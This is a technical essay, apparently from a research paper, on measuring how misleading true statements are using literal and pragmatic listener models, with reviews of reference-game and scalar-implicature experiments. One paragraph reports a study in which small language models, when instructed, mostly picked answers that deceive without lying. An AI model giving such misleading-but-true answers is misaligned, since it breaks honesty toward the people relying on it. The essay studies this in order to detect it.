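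Costs don't help with Bronston. "Yes" and "no" are equally short, so L1 stays at 1/2 whatever the cost of the company answer. Only an uneven prior moves L1 away from 1/2, and it does so towards whatever the reader already believed. If the examiner had been 80% sure that there was a personal account, L1 would move to 91% after hearing about the company. The same mechanism made L1 infer Peter's presence from Mary's in the example of the couple. A hostile examiner might well become more certain after such an answer, but presumably because it sounded evasive. The basic L1 can't represent evasion, since its speaker always wants to inform.

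A second approach restricts the list of alternatives. Bergen and colleagues summarise a theory by Danny Fox and Roni Katzir in which a fixed set of operations builds the alternatives to a sentence. The resulting stronger alternatives are always consistent with each other, so "all" and "some but not all" cannot both appear. Cremers and colleagues observe that leaving an utterance off the list is equivalent to giving it an infinite cost, so this approach is an extreme version of the first repair, and it works well for "some".

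L1's result for Bronston depends on what kind of answer he was giving. Reboul treats the reply as another partial list. If the examiner heard his own question as "Who has had Swiss accounts?", the alternatives are "I did", "the company did", "both" and "neither", and L1's probability that Bronston had a personal account is 1/5, as with Nora's present. If the examiner heard a yes-or-no question, "no" is also an alternative, and the reply doesn't change L1's prior. I find the first reading natural, but someone has to make that judgement about the conversation before applying the formulas.

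Generating the alternatives automatically would at least stop the scorer from choosing a convenient list. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) observe in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning* that researchers usually write the list by hand and sometimes construct it to improve the model's predictions. In their framework, language models propose the alternatives and evaluate them, for instance by judging whether an expression is true in a given state, while fixed rules do the rest of the reasoning. The proposed alternatives suited pragmatic modelling well. The evaluations were less reliable, and worked better for intuitive judgements than for formal or theoretical measures. That is a drawback for an L1 score, which needs truth values and costs for every alternative. Better alternatives would not solve the symmetry problem either, because a language model that proposes "yes" will surely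 propose "no" as well.

The last repair makes the listener uncertain about what the words mean. Bergen and colleagues introduced this kind of uncertainty for other purposes, but it bears on symmetry too. Suppose L1 thinks it equally likely that "the company did" has its plain meaning or means "only the company did", and that S1 knows which. On the plain meaning, S1 says it with probability 1/3 in either state. On the stronger meaning, S1 never says it if there was a personal account, and says it half the time if there was none, because "no" is then equally good. Averaging over the two meanings gives:

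L1(personal account | "the company did") = (1/6) / (1/6 + 5/12) = 2/7

The score is −0.56, even with "no" on the list. The same calculation for "some", with "some but not all" on the list with no extra penalty, also gives 2/7, which is a score of −0.15 in the factory case. But this repair works only because the listener considers a silent "only" but not a silent "as well". If L1 gave equal weight to a third meaning, "the company did, as well as me", the probability would return to 1/2. The repair therefore relies on the grammatical claim that English supplies a silent "only" but not a silent "as well".

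Some linguists think the silent "only" should explain these inferences without any reasoning about speakers. In an example from Asherov, Fox and Katzir (2021), *Reference games and the nature of exhaustification*, one crate holds a banana and a pear, another holds a banana, an apple and an orange, and someone says "Pick the crate with a banana." A speaker who chose at random among the fruit in a crate would say "banana" half the time for the first and a third of the time for the second, so a listener who reasons about that speaker should favour the first, by 0.6 to 0.4. According to Asherov and colleagues, people don't know which crate is meant. The silent "only" predicts this, since neither crate contains only a banana. They rely on their own intuitions for this case rather than an experiment, but if they are right, scoring with L1 can also condemn a text for an inference that readers don't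 draw. Their objection extends to models that add the silent "only" and keep the reasoning about speakers, as the calculation with 2/7 does.

With any of these repairs, L1's verdict on evasive answers still depends on judgement. High enough utterance costs fix the "some" case. The Bronston case needs either a restricted list of alternatives or an asymmetry in the available meanings, and either way the modeller's choice determines much of the score.

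### Misleading through relevance or through what usually happens

Some evasive answers are not about the subject of the question. Berger gave three small language models questions with an honest answer, a false one, and one that was misleading but not false, and asked them to deceive without lying. In a question about the hippopotamus's diet, the misleading answer was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey such as antelope and zebras. After two worked examples, Gemma-2-9b-IT chose the misleading answer for 74 of the 97 questions and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 67. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 did no better than chance.

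A reader who takes the hippopotamus answer to be relevant will conclude that the animal is a predator. L0 won't draw that conclusion, because the sentence is true whatever hippos eat. The basic L1 won't either, because "it is a herbivore" and "it is a carnivore" are equally good alternatives, which leaves L1 at its prior. The inference depends on Grice's maxim of Relation, which S1's formula represents only as informativeness about the state. Berger's answers show that L1 catches only some kinds of implicature.

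Other sentences mislead by inviting the reader to fill in what usually happens. In one story from *Are false implicatures lies?* (Weissman and Terkourafi, 2018), a witness reports that in a fit of rage Sarah picked up a hammer and broke a statue. She did both, but she broke the statue by kicking it over. Weissman and Terkourafi first tested with a small group of people whether each story suggested the intended false conclusion, here that Sarah had used the hammer. After they revised some of the stories, more than 70% of the ratings for each story went in the expected direction.

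L0 can catch this one. Suppose the reader knows that Sarah broke the statue, initially gives hammering and kicking a probability of 1/2 each, and believes that someone who first picks up a hammer is nine times as likely to use it as to kick. After the report, L0 gives kicking a probability of 0.1, so the score for "she kicked it" is −1.61. Like the selective test result in the unsafe product example, the report is true evidence that supports a false conclusion. If the witness could just as easily have said "smashed it with the hammer" or "kicked it over", L1 lowers the probability of kicking further, to 0.02, for a score of −3.18. L1 assumes that a witness who saw the less likely event would probably say so. The same reasoning gave the wrong result for Mary and Peter, but here it agrees with what people infer.

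### Silence

Suppose one batch in the factory was contaminated, and the system's weekly report doesn't mention it. The manager's prior probability of contamination was 0.1. For L0, silence is like a sentence that is true in every state. It rules out nothing, so the score is zero on every claim, however serious the omission.

For L1 the result depends on whether saying nothing counts as an utterance. If the list contains only sentences, an omission is not an event that L1 can interpret, so its belief about contamination doesn't change. If saying nothing is on the list beside "one batch was contaminated", L1 can ask when S1 would keep quiet:

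S1(silence | contamination) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 1) = 1/11

S1 always says nothing when there was no contamination, because the list has no sentence for that state. When the report doesn't mention contamination, L1 lowers its probability from 0.1 to 0.01, and the score is −2.30. L1 infers more from silence about a rarer event, because L0 assigns that event a lower probability unless the report mentions it, which makes S1 more likely to mention it when it happens.

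Two changes weaken the result. If mentioning the contamination has an utterance cost of 2, L1's probability is 0.045 and the score is −0.80. If the system could also have written "no batch was contaminated", the probability is 0.02 and the score is −1.57. With even priors, adding that alternative would cancel the inference completely, as adding "no" did for Bronston.

Deciding which omissions should count as evidence is the harder problem, because every report leaves out countless true facts. An L1 that treated each omission as a choice would assign a lower probability to every rare event the report didn't mention, including events nobody would expect a weekly production report to cover. The manager draws a conclusion about contamination because she thinks the system knew whether there was any and that such a report would normally mention it. Someone has to supply both assumptions before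 L1 can score an omission.

The option of writing nothing can also explain why a true and apparently harmless sentence misleads. Weissman and Terkourafi retell a story about a ship's mate who is angry with his captain and writes in the logbook that the captain is not drunk today. Nobody bothers to record what happens every day, so a reader infers that the captain is usually drunk. L0 learns only that the captain was sober that day. L1 can infer that he is usually drunk, but only if the mate could have written nothing and L1 is unsure what is normal on that ship.

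### Pretending not to know

A vague answer can also mislead a reader about what the speaker knows. Reboul's example is someone who, when asked where Anne lives, answers "Somewhere in South Burgundy, I believe." The answer suggests that the speaker can't be more precise, which may be false, but it doesn't suggest that any particular village is wrong.

The basic L1 can't form this false belief because it assumes that the speaker knows the state, but the more general version by Bergen and colleagues can. Suppose that in their classroom example with two states, the speaker may or may not have seen the results, all four combinations have a probability of 1/4, and the speaker can say "some" or "all". A speaker who hasn't seen the results can't be sure that "all" is true, so S1 says "some". After hearing "some", L1 raises the probability that the speaker hasn't looked from 0.5 to 0.6. It also lowers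 the probability that everyone passed from 0.5 to 0.4, whereas it would lower it to 0.25 if the speaker certainly knew. If the speaker had seen that everyone passed, the answer misled L1 on both points. The error about the results is smaller than it would be with a speaker who certainly knew, because L1 partly attributes "some" to ignorance. A score that covers only the test results would miss the error about whether the speaker had looked.

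### Rounded numbers and hyperbole

L0 also makes the reverse error of condemning sentences that mislead nobody. A mother who has told her son about thirty times to shut the gate says, "I've told you a million times to shut the gate." Taken literally, her sentence rules out thirty, so L0 gives the true number a probability of zero and the score is minus infinity. The basic L1 gives the same score because it assumes that speakers never say anything false, which means she must have told him a million times.

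Justine Kao and colleagues (2014) solved this problem with a listener who also infers what the speaker wants to convey. A speaker may care about the number, about her feelings, or about both. If she cares only about showing that she is annoyed, she chooses the words that lead L0 to the right belief about her annoyance, and it doesn't matter to her that L0 ends up with an absurd number. With s for the number, a for her feelings and g for her goal, the speaker and the listener become:

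S1(u|s, a, g) ∝ exp(α · (log L0(g(s, a)|u) − C(u)))

L1(s, a|u) ∝ P(s, a) · Σ_g P(g) · S1(u|s, a, g)

Here g(s, a) is the part of the situation that the speaker cares about, and Σ_g adds up over her possible goals. Suppose there are three possible numbers, with a sentence for each, and the speaker is equally likely to care about the number or about her annoyance. The priors and the result after "a million times" might look like this:

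| Times she has told him | Before | Probability that she is annoyed, given this number | After "a million times" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.0009 |

This extended L1 nearly doubles its probability for the true number, a score of +0.67, and raises the probability that she is annoyed from 0.30 to 0.97. It would still penalize "thirty times" if she had told him three times, because the probability of the true number would fall from 0.60 to 0.26, a score of −0.84. L0 and the basic L1 give both sentences minus infinity. The extended L1 scores them differently because thirty is a believable number under its priors and a million isn't, so the scores are reliable only if the priors are.

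Rounding works in much the same way, but here the speaker may or may not care about precision. Suppose 51 people came to a meeting and someone says "fifty". If "fifty" means exactly fifty, L0 and the basic L1 condemn it. Now suppose that the speaker is equally likely to want to convey the exact number or only the approximate size, that 50 and 51 are equally likely beforehand, and that "fifty-one" has an utterance cost 1 higher than "fifty". The extended L1 then gives 51 a probability of 0.30 after hearing "fifty" and 0.83 after hearing "fifty-one". It interprets the round number more loosely than the precise one, as people do.

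For rounded numbers, the choice of claim can matter more than the choice of reader. The score for the exact number is still negative here, at −0.52, although hardly anyone would call the answer misleading. Most readers care whether about fifty people came, and the answer gets that right. But if a rule required an extra exit for meetings of more than fifty, the same answer would mislead a reader who needed to know whether the rule applied.

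The literal meaning of number words is also unclear. If "three batches failed" means "at least three", it is true when eight failed, and L0 lets it pass. If it means "exactly three", it is false. Weissman and Terkourafi asked 60 people to rate on a seven-point scale whether speakers in short stories had lied. Of the 14 types of false implicature they tested, the number-word type was one of only three with ratings similar to those for outright lies. This suggests many people treat "exactly" as part of what the speaker said, although a judgement about lying is only indirect evidence of what a reader would believe.

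### Irony, and pretending to be ironic

A friend comes in from a storm and says "Lovely weather." L0 and the basic L1 both take the words literally, so they condemn the remark. Adding the speaker's feelings to L1 is not enough here, because "lovely" conveys the wrong feeling as well as the wrong weather. The extended L1 must also consider something that the words and the truth share, such as the strength of the feeling. A speaker can then call a storm "lovely" to convey a strong reaction to the weather, and a listener who can see the rain will work out that the reaction is bad.

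Weissman and Terkourafi tested a literally true sentence that is meant to deceive. Charles, who is known for his sarcasm, drives his car into a wall on purpose to get sympathy. Jim stops and asks whether he had an accident, and Charles says, "Noooo, I totally crashed my car deliberately!", wanting Jim to take it as a joke. L0 and the basic L1 interpret the sentence literally and end up closer to the truth. Only a listener that allows for irony ends up with the false belief that the crash was an accident. So the extension needed to avoid condemning hyperbole and honest irony is also needed to catch this deception.

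The participants' average rating was 2.65 on the scale from "definitely not a lie" to "definitely a lie". But they gave 4.35 to the version in which the crash really was an accident and Charles was only being sarcastic, and Weissman and Terkourafi left the item out of their main analysis. The ratings also don't measure how many people in Jim's position would have believed the crash was an accident.

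### The verdicts side by side

In the table, a reader "catches" a misleading text if the score for the relevant claim is negative, "misses" it if the score is zero or positive, and "condemns" a harmless text if the score is negative.

| Text | Misleads ordinary readers? | L0 | Basic L1 | What changes L1's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Some batches failed" (all did) | Yes | Misses | Catches | "Some but not all" on the list at little or no extra cost |
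| Partial list ("a present for Laurel") | Yes | Misses | Catches | "Only Laurel" on the list; length of the full list |
| Evasive answer ("the company did") | Yes | Misses | Catches without "no", misses with it | Whether the question calls for a list or for yes or no |
| Irrelevant answer (the hippopotamus) | Yes | Misses | Misses | Would need a term for relevance |
| Invited guess (the hammer) | Yes | Catches | Catches | The reader's expectations |
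| Silence about a relevant fact | If the reader expected a mention | Misses | Misses, unless silence is on the list | Cost of mentioning it; whether the writer knew |
| Feigned ignorance | Yes, about what the speaker knows | Misses | Misses | Uncertainty about the speaker's knowledge |
| Rounded number | Rarely | Condemns | Condemns | Inferring how precise the speaker wants to be; scoring the approximate claim |
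| Hyperbole ("a million times") | No | Condemns | Condemns | Inferring what the speaker wants to convey |
| Irony ("lovely weather") | No | Condemns | Condemns | The same, with strength of feeling included |
| Truth told as if ironic | Yes | Misses | Misses | Allowing for irony |

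## Which level do people match in controlled language games?

Whether "some batches failed" misleads readers depends on whether they read more like L0 or L1. Reference games are the most controlled way to test this. A listener sees a few objects, receives one word from a speaker and picks the object they think the speaker meant. The experimenter chooses the words and what each one applies to, so the alternatives are known, whereas those for Bronston's answer about the Swiss account are open to dispute.

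### Two displays that tell readers apart

Franke and Degen (2016), in *Reasoning in Reference Games*, used cartoon monsters and robots that wear hats or scarves. The speaker can send one of four messages: "green monster", "purple monster", "red hat" or "blue hat". There is no message for robots or for scarves. (The messages were pictures, but they work like words.)

In a "simple" item, the listener might see a robot with a red hat, a purple monster with a red hat and a green monster with a scarf, and receive the message "red hat". Taken literally, the message fits the robot and the purple monster equally well. But the robot is the better guess, because a speaker who meant the purple monster could have sent "purple monster", while a speaker who meant the robot had no other true message.

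In a "complex" item, a green monster in a red hat replaces the robot. A second message is now true of each monster in a red hat. "Purple monster" would fit only the purple one, but "green monster" would also fit the monster with the scarf. An informative speaker therefore had more reason to avoid "red hat" for the purple monster, so the listener should pick the green monster with the hat.

It is possible to solve the simple item without assuming that the speaker tries to be informative. A literal speaker, who picks at random among the true messages, sends "red hat" every time for the robot but only half the time for the purple monster. Franke and Degen call a listener who reasons about this speaker "exhaustive". On the complex item the exhaustive listener can only guess, because the random speaker sends "red hat" half the time for either monster. With equal priors, no costs and α = 1, the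 readers give the better candidate these probabilities:

| Reader | Simple item | Complex item |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Exhaustive listener | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| L1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| L2 | 0.83 | 0.69 |

Simple items separate L0 from the other three readers, and complex items separate the exhaustive listener from L1. L2 differs from L1 only in degree, and a higher α would raise L1's numbers in the same way, so these items provide no evidence specific to L2. Franke and Degen count the exhaustive listener as level 1 and L1 as level 2, so their "level-2" listeners are L1 readers in the terms used here, not L2 readers.

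### The first experiments

Frank and Goodman ran their coloured-shapes game online and showed each participant one display. One group heard a word such as "blue" and bet on which object the speaker meant. A second group made the same bet without understanding the word, which measured how much each object stood out. Frank and Goodman used the second group's bets as the prior, set α to 1 and found a correlation of 0.99 between L1's predictions and the first group's bets.

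However, most of the displays could not have distinguished L1 from L0. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) re-examined the materials in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*. In about a third of the items, the word fitted only one object, and in about 40%, reasoning about the speaker could not help. Only about 17% allowed L1 to single out one object among several that fitted the word. From the published graph, they judge that listeners who heard a colour word in those displays split about evenly between the two candidates.

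A correlation of 0.99 proves little here, as a small example shows. In a display where the word fits only one object, L0 and L1 both predict 1, 0 and 0 for the three objects. In the display with the blue square, the blue circle and the green square, after "blue" L0 predicts 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and L1 predicts 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Across these six numbers, the two models' predictions have a correlation of 0.99, so responses that matched L0 exactly would also have a correlation of 0.99 with L1.

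Degen, Franke and Jäger (2013), in *Cost-Based Pragmatic Inference about Referential Expressions*, focused on items where the readers' choices differ. They taught 48 people four words of an invented language (RAV, ZUB, XEK and KOR) for the two monsters and two hats, and had them practise until they could produce every word correctly. Each person then interpreted six simple and six complex messages among 24 fillers. They chose the better candidate 66% of the time on simple items and 50% on complex ones. Their performance on complex items was not reliably different from that on fillers with two identical candidates, where they could only guess. As a group, these listeners went beyond L0 but showed no sign of L1's further step.

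A third experiment in the same paper, with 240 people, bears on the dispute about "some but not all". Its language also had words for the robot and the scarf. If the robot's word takes no extra effort to produce, the symmetry problem returns and L1 no longer favours the robot after "red hat". Degen and colleagues tested the effort-based repair by varying the length of the two new words. Both had three letters like the other words in one group, while in the other group one had four letters and one had six. Participants spelled words out by clicking on letters and earned a bonus for speed.

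Listeners drew the inference more often when the missing word had six letters than when it had four, as the cost term predicts. The difference between the group with equally short words and the group with longer ones was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. These results give some experimental support for treating length as a cost.

Degen and colleagues also fitted a model in which people differ in how many steps they reason. The best-fitting average for listeners was 0.625 steps. The model assumes that the number of steps follows a Poisson distribution, so this average puts about 54% of listeners at zero steps, 33% at one and 13% at two or more. These percentages depend on the assumed distribution, because the experimenters did not classify individual people. The model's correlation with the data was again 0.99.

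### Sorting individual listeners

Franke and Degen did classify individuals. They recruited 60 listeners through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and excluded the 15% who made the most errors on items with a clear answer, which left 51. Each listener first played the speaker four times, so they knew what the speaker could and could not say. They then saw 66 displays, made up of 12 simple items, 12 complex items and 42 fillers.

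Listeners chose the better candidate in 77% of simple items and 57% of complex ones. When the candidates were identical, they chose the one designated as correct 46% of the time, and when only one candidate fit, they were right 99% of the time. The complex items were hard, but the group still did better on them than guessing. Results stayed the same throughout, so people did not learn how to solve the items as they went.

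The averages of 77% and 57% are close to the 75% and 60% that L1 predicts at α = 1. Franke and Degen fitted an L1 model with measured salience to the group's choices and an S1 model to the choices of a separate group of speakers. The correlation over both sets was 0.997. Alone, the averages would suggest that people are L1 readers.

The individual answers contradict this. Some people solved the simple items and guessed on the complex ones, some guessed on both, and a few solved both. Franke and Degen fitted a model in which every listener has one fixed type and the shares of the types are free to vary:

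| Type of listener | Estimated share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Literal (L0) | 30% | 17–44% |
| Exhaustive | 56% | 41–70% |
| L1 | 14% | 5–24% |

This mixture produces nearly the same averages as a group made up entirely of L1 readers, even though only one person in seven is an L1 reader. If all readers always chose their best guess and tossed a coin when they had none, the group would pick the better candidate in 85% of simple items and 57% of complex ones. With the error rate Franke and Degen estimated, and treating the objects as equally salient, I get about 76% and 55%.

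A model with free shares can always fit at least as well as one with fixed shares, so Franke and Degen compared how probable the data were under each model before any fitting, which penalizes unnecessary flexibility. The data were tens of billions of times more probable under the free mixture than even under a model in which exactly 95% of listeners, rather than all of them, were L1 readers. I take this as very strong evidence that listeners were not all alike, but weaker evidence for the exact shares, because the intervals are wide and the model assumes that everyone has the same error rate and keeps one type throughout. The model also had no type deeper than L1, so the analysis could not have detected L2 readers.

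Speakers were much more uniform than listeners. In a parallel experiment with 50 speakers in the analysis, an estimated 84% were S1 speakers and 12% were literal. The same comparison moderately favoured the model in which 95% of speakers were S1, by a factor of about four, although it rejected a version with 99%. Most speakers chose their words for a literal listener, as S1 does, but few listeners fully worked out what such a speaker would have said.

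### A literal reader with a prior

In a reference game, some objects attract more attention and seem more likely to be the topic, and L0's prior has to reflect this. Sikos and colleagues asked whether L1 explains anything beyond such a prior. Their baseline listener rules out the objects the word doesn't fit and chooses among the rest by salience alone. This is equivalent to an RSA listener with α = 0.

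The experiments used coloured objects such as boots, mitts and fish. Each participant answered one question, either as a listener who heard a colour or shape word, as a speaker (in the first experiment only) or in a salience task where the partner said something incomprehensible. The first experiment covered 24 combinations of display and word, and L1 and the baseline predict different choices for eight of them. The second used only displays like a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot, where L1 favours the blue boot after either "blue" or "boot". The third used the eight combinations from the first experiment and added a story meant to make people try harder, in which a villain had planted a bomb and a member of the bomb squad was sending the clue.

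The table's two middle columns give the percentage of listeners who picked the option to which L1 assigns the highest probability, in displays like the one with the boots and the mitt. The correlations cover all combinations in each experiment except those where the word's literal meaning alone determined the answer.

| Experiment | Listeners | Colour word | Shape word | Correlation, baseline | Correlation, L1 |
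|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,098 | 49% | 46% | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Second | 960 | 60% | 45% | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Third | 405 | 61% | 37% | 0.81 | 0.80 |

The baseline did significantly better than L1 in the first experiment, and the differences in the other two were not significant. In the second and third experiments, listeners favoured L1's candidate when they heard a colour word but not when they heard a shape word. In the third, they significantly preferred the other object after a shape word. RSA doesn't explain why "blue" and "boot" had different effects, because the two words are equally informative in these displays. Sikos and colleagues suggest that people expect a noun when someone names an object, and that an unexpected adjective makes them think about why the speaker chose it.

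Another of their displays shows how L1 can correlate highly with listeners' choices without its reasoning about the speaker contributing. The listener sees two identical blue boots and a blue mitt, and hears "blue". With equal priors, L1 gives the mitt a probability of only 0.24, since a speaker who meant it would have said "mitt". But in the salience task, 69% of people had picked the mitt, the only object with a unique feature. With that prior, L1 gives it 0.58 and the baseline gives it 0.69, while 79% of listeners chose it. L1 predicts the popular choice because of the prior, and its reasoning about the speaker makes the prediction less accurate. Across displays of this type in the first experiment, L1's correlation with the listeners' choices was 0.92 with the measured prior and −0.99 with an equal one.

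A good fit for L1 is therefore weak evidence against L0, because both models use the same literal meaning and prior, which determine most of their predictions. Evidence for L1 has to come from cases where their predictions differ, with the prior measured separately, and a fit should count in L1's favour only by the amount that it beats the baseline.

The results of Sikos and colleagues conflict less with Franke and Degen's than they seem to. Every object in the Sikos games had exactly one colour word and one shape word, so a random speaker would use each word half the time for any object, and the exhaustive listener therefore agrees with L0. The display with the boots and the mitt has the same structure as Franke and Degen's complex items, on which they also found only a small departure from guessing. Neither set of results supports treating L1's full reasoning as the usual way people play.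 The later experiments did not include displays like the one with the robot, where listeners do clearly better than chance.

There are also reasons not to rely too heavily on the baseline. Sikos and colleagues acknowledge that the salience task asks what a speaker is likely to talk about, so the "literal" prior may already contain some reasoning about speakers. They compared the baseline only with an L1 at α = 1, and a weaker L1 with α between 0 and 1 might have beaten both. Because each person gave only one answer, they also could not have identified a minority of L1 readers. If one reader in seven is L1 and the others guess, the preferred object gets 57% of the choices, which is hard to distinguish from 50% with about 90 answers per word.

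Their speakers behaved much as S1 predicts. In displays like the one with the boots, when only one of the two words identified the object, between 90% and 94% of speakers chose it. L1's assumption that speakers choose the more informative word was right, and listeners would have done better if they had relied on it.

### Do correct answers come from reasoning about the speaker?

A listener may pick the robot because the speaker had no other word for it, or because robots look interesting. To examine this, Mayn (2026), in *The Dynamics of Pragmatics*, asked participants to explain their strategy after the last item, then coded their explanations and compared them with their choices. She also varied the visual properties of the displays. Some features of the monsters and robots let people answer correctly without pragmatic reasoning. A version with geometric shapes and colours was less prone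 to this.

That makes Franke and Degen's estimated shares less reliable, since some of the people classified as exhaustive or L1 may have used a visual shortcut. It also affects the results of Degen and colleagues, who used the same type of picture. Mayn still found differences between people with the less biased displays and a much larger sample. But performance varied gradually instead of forming three clusters, so the three types are better understood as rough regions on a scale than as kinds of people.

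The abilities that predict success also indicate what the game measures. In *Individual Differences in a Pragmatic Reference Game*, Mayn and Demberg (2022) repeated Franke and Degen's experiment with 95 new recruits and got similar results (81% on simple items and 52% on complex ones). They then related performance to scores on other tests, and did the same in a second experiment with 101 recruits. After exclusions and dropouts, the main analyses covered 47 and 68 people respectively.

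In both experiments, people did better if they scored well on a cognitive reflection test, which consists of trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. Scores on an abstract reasoning test with visual patterns predicted performance only in the second experiment. Working memory had no detectable effect in either experiment, nor did scores on a questionnaire about autistic traits, which Mayn and Demberg used to measure socio-pragmatic ability. With her larger sample, Mayn found effects of logical reasoning and of Theory of Mind, the ability to reason about other people's mental states, but again found none of working memory.

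People describe themselves in the questionnaire, so its null result only weakly contradicts the later finding. Together, the experiments suggest that listeners do think about the speaker, but that the game is also a logic puzzle. Someone who fails a complex item may understand implicatures well in conversation but give up on the puzzle. I would therefore not use the low share of L1 listeners to estimate how often people look for implied meanings elsewhere.

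### The same words from a different speaker

If the listener doubts that the speaker chooses words well, the same word should imply less. Mayn models this doubt as uncertainty about whether the speaker is S1 or a literal speaker. On the complex item, a listener who considers both equally likely assigns the better candidate a probability of 0.55, compared with L1's 0.60.

More participants took an ambiguous message literally when Mayn told them it came from a four-year-old than when it came from an adult. Those who still drew the pragmatic inference tended to be less sure of it. The uncertainty model can explain this lower confidence more easily than it can explain why fewer people drew the inference at all. Mayn suggests that some people thought the inference wasn't worth the effort when the speaker might not have chosen the words carefully.

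She also told some participants that the messages came from ChatGPT. When asked directly, they rated its pragmatic competence very highly, but in the game they interpreted its messages literally more often than messages from an adult. Results with human speakers may therefore overstate how much people infer from AI-written text, and a reference reader for such text can't be chosen just by asking users how clever they think the system is.

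In another condition, the speaker was a simple program that chose at random among the true descriptions. In the simple display with the robot, "red hat" from such a program still favours the robot by two to one, which is the ratio an exhaustive listener would calculate. But participants who believed the speaker was such a program mostly took its messages literally.

This result makes me doubt the usual description of the largest group in Franke and Degen. If those listeners were imagining a speaker who picks true messages at random, telling people that the speaker does so should not make them less likely to draw the inference. It seems more likely that many of them do think "she would have said 'purple monster'", as L1 does, but lose track when the display requires a longer comparison. The choices on complex items can't distinguish this explanation from exhaustive reasoning, but if it is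 right, ordinary readers of "some" are closer to L1 than the 14% suggests.

Listeners also learn about a speaker as they go along. Mayn had participants play with two speakers, one of whom behaved more competently than the other. Listeners became more confident in their interpretations of the competent speaker and less confident in those of the other. The same happened when people built three-dimensional structures from two speakers' written instructions. One speaker left out only information that the builder could infer from context, while the other sometimes left out information that nobody could have inferred. Some participants did not adapt at all, so here too a single model reader does not capture the differences between people.

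### From picking shapes to reading prose

"Some batches failed" resembles the simple item. The state in which some but not all batches failed corresponds to the robot, because "some" is the only short word for it. The state in which all failed corresponds to the purple monster, which has a word of its own. The relevant result is therefore that 66% to 81% of choices on simple items were correct, which counts against L0 as a description of most readers. The near-chance results on complex items matter for texts whose implications depend on comparing how informative several alternatives would have been.

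But a person's choice of object doesn't show how strongly they believe it is the right one. In the factory example, "some batches failed" scored zero with an exhaustive listener. If forced to choose, the same listener would pick "some but not all" every time and look just like an L1 reader who had been badly misled. Frank and Goodman's bets come closer to measuring belief, but most of the later experiments recorded only choices, and the percentage of people who choose an object can't be used as the probability that each of them gives it.

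If the shares from Franke and Degen applied to the factory, then at α = 1, 30% of readers would score +0.41, 56% would score zero and 14%, the L1 readers, would score −0.29, for an average of +0.08. If α were instead about 5.9, the value Franke and Degen estimated for their listener model, the L1 readers would score −2.99 and the average would be −0.29. The same audience could therefore be slightly better informed or clearly misled on average, depending on how strongly the L1 minority reacts.

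Nobody has shown that these shares apply outside the game. Franke and Degen leave open whether a person who reasons in a certain way in one pragmatic task does so in another. In the game, listeners see every alternative on the screen, are told who is speaking and answer one message at a time. A manager reading a report has to think of what the writer could have written instead, which should make some implicatures harder to draw. But she has heard "some" contrasted with "all" since childhood, so she may not need to work anything out to take "some batches failed" as implying that others passed. Experiments with whole sentences can measure how often people draw such implicatures.

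## Do readers of ordinary sentences and texts take in what is only implied?

In the usual experiment with whole sentences, people judge whether a sentence like "Some elephants are mammals" is true or false. Psychologists call such a sentence underinformative, because "all" would also have been true and would have told the reader more. "Some batches failed" is underinformative in the same way if every batch failed. People who take "some" to mean "at least one" answer "true", which researchers usually count as the literal answer, and people who take it to mean "some but not all" answer "false", which researchers usually count as the pragmatic one.

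### How people judge underinformative sentences

In *When children are more logical than adults*, Noveck (2001) gave French sentences with "certains" ("some") to 31 eight-year-olds, 30 ten-year-olds and 15 adults. The children mostly accepted "some" where "all" was true, while the adults disagreed with one another. Children of seven and nine also accepted "might" more often than adults when "must" was true. Practice with that task could make adults more literal too, so even a competent adult's answer depends partly on what they have just practiced. Children's answers may also depend on the task. *Why children and adults sometimes (but not always) compute implicatures*, by Guasti, Chierchia and colleagues, cites later studies in which the demands of the experiment seemed to explain some of the children's apparent failures to infer what was implied.

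Later experiments with adults produced very different proportions. Bott and Noveck (2004), in *Some utterances are underinformative*, found a roughly even split when people were free to interpret "some" as they liked. De Neys and Schaeken (2007), in *When People Are More Logical Under Cognitive Load*, tested 56 psychology students in Leuven, who answered "false" 76% of the time. Bull-Morales, Noveck and Bott (2025), in *Most pragmatic responses to underinformative some-statements are associated with scalar implicatures*, report three experiments in which the figure was between 34% and 42%.

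These differences are large enough to change whether the factory's answer gets a positive or negative average score. Suppose that everyone who answers "false" reads "some batches failed" as L1 does at α = 1, which gives a score of −0.29, and that everyone else reads it as L0 does, which gives +0.41. The average is then negative only if more than about 58% of readers answer "false".

| Experiment | People | "False" answers | Average score for "some batches failed" |
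|---|---|---|---|
| De Neys and Schaeken, easy memory task | 56 | 79% | −0.14 |
| De Neys and Schaeken, hard memory task | the same 56 | 73% | −0.10 |
| Bull-Morales and colleagues, first | 52 | 42% | +0.11 |
| Bull-Morales and colleagues, second | 103 | 41% | +0.12 |
| Bull-Morales and colleagues, third | 100 | 34% | +0.17 |

De Neys and Schaeken suspect that their figure was high because half of their sentences were underinformative, against one in six in the earlier French experiment. People may find an inference easier when they have to make it on every second trial. The later results fit this explanation, since 10 of the 45 sentences that Bull-Morales and colleagues used were underinformative. But the experiments also differed in language and training, and nobody has separated these factors. The percentage of "pragmatic readers" in one such experiment is therefore a poor estimate of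 how many readers a report would mislead.

### Does the inference take effort?

If getting from "some" to "not all" took effort, a busy manager might stop at the literal meaning. The linguist Stephen Levinson proposed that hearers make this inference automatically, by the rule "what isn't said isn't", and reach the literal meaning only by cancelling the inference afterwards. Relevance theory instead predicts that hearers start from the meaning of the words and go further only when that seems worth the effort.

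Bott and Noveck tested these predictions in four experiments. In the first two, they told people how to interpret "some", and people were slower and less accurate when told it meant "some but not all". In the third, people chose their own interpretation, and those who answered pragmatically took longest. In the fourth, people gave more pragmatic answers when given more time to respond. These results contradict the idea that people reach the literal meaning only after the pragmatic one.

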